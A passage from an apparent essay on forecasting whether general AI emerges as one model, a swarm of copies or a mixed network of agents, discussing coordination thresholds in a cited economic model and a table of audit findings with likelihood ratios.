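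*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), a shorter essay by the same three authors, argues that crossing such coordination thresholds, not just improving AI's skills, would trigger economic transformation. Imas adds that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination. In the illustrative example, two coordinators who rank last on both task skills raise the output of twelve specialists from 165 to 182 units. A test of each worker alone would miss most of the coordinators' value.

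Imas and colleagues call their formula a little ad hoc and say their scenarios are not forecasts. They think current AI coordinates poorly. They report that, in OpenAI researchers' experience, agents trained in groups easily settle into working independently. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly in Anthropic's game experiment.

In their model, a network might gain from better coordination or from more varied members. Better coordination lets a firm use more copies of an agent productively, but only members with different skills fill the gaps in what the firm can do. If every agent scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, the firm's competence is 1.8 however many copies it runs. With an equal mix of coders and writers, its competence is 5.

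Sudden economic change would therefore be a poor sign of a patchwork. Imas and colleagues describe a "minimal AGI" that matches the average human in competence and coordination but has not crossed the threshold, so a single model could be general for some time before its copies learned to coordinate well enough to transform the economy.

### What each criterion is worth

Anthropic's experiments used copies of its own models and did not test a network across many domains. These experiments were about equally likely whether general AI arrives as a single model, a swarm or a mixed network, so the hypothetical forecaster should keep the probabilities of those outcomes at about 58, 38 and 4 per cent respectively.

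The criteria could become more informative. The probabilities below are judgements about what auditors with good access would find by the end of 2028. The last two columns give the resulting likelihood ratios relative to a single model.

| Finding | Single model | Swarm | Mixed network | Ratio for swarm | Ratio for mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network routinely solves tasks no member can, across many domains and at equal cost | 5% | 30% | 40% | 6 | 8 |
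| Coalitions solve harder tasks than in 2026 | 95% | 97% | 97% | about 1 | about 1 |
| New collaborations keep adding abilities while the models stay fixed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stable, dense clusters form in the interaction graph | 70% | 85% | 85% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The full test is by far the most informative. If a network passed, the forecaster's probabilities would move to about 18 per cent for a single model, 72 for a swarm and 10 for a mixed network. The swarm would get most of the probability because it started with much more and the test doesn't show whether the members are copies. To tell the two kinds of network apart, auditors would have to record which models the members ran on and repeat the tasks with copies of the best one.

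If auditors ran the full test and every network failed, the result would favour a single model over a mixed network by a factor of about 1.6. The forecaster should not change the forecast if nobody ran the test. The four signs also overlap, so the forecaster should not multiply their ratios.
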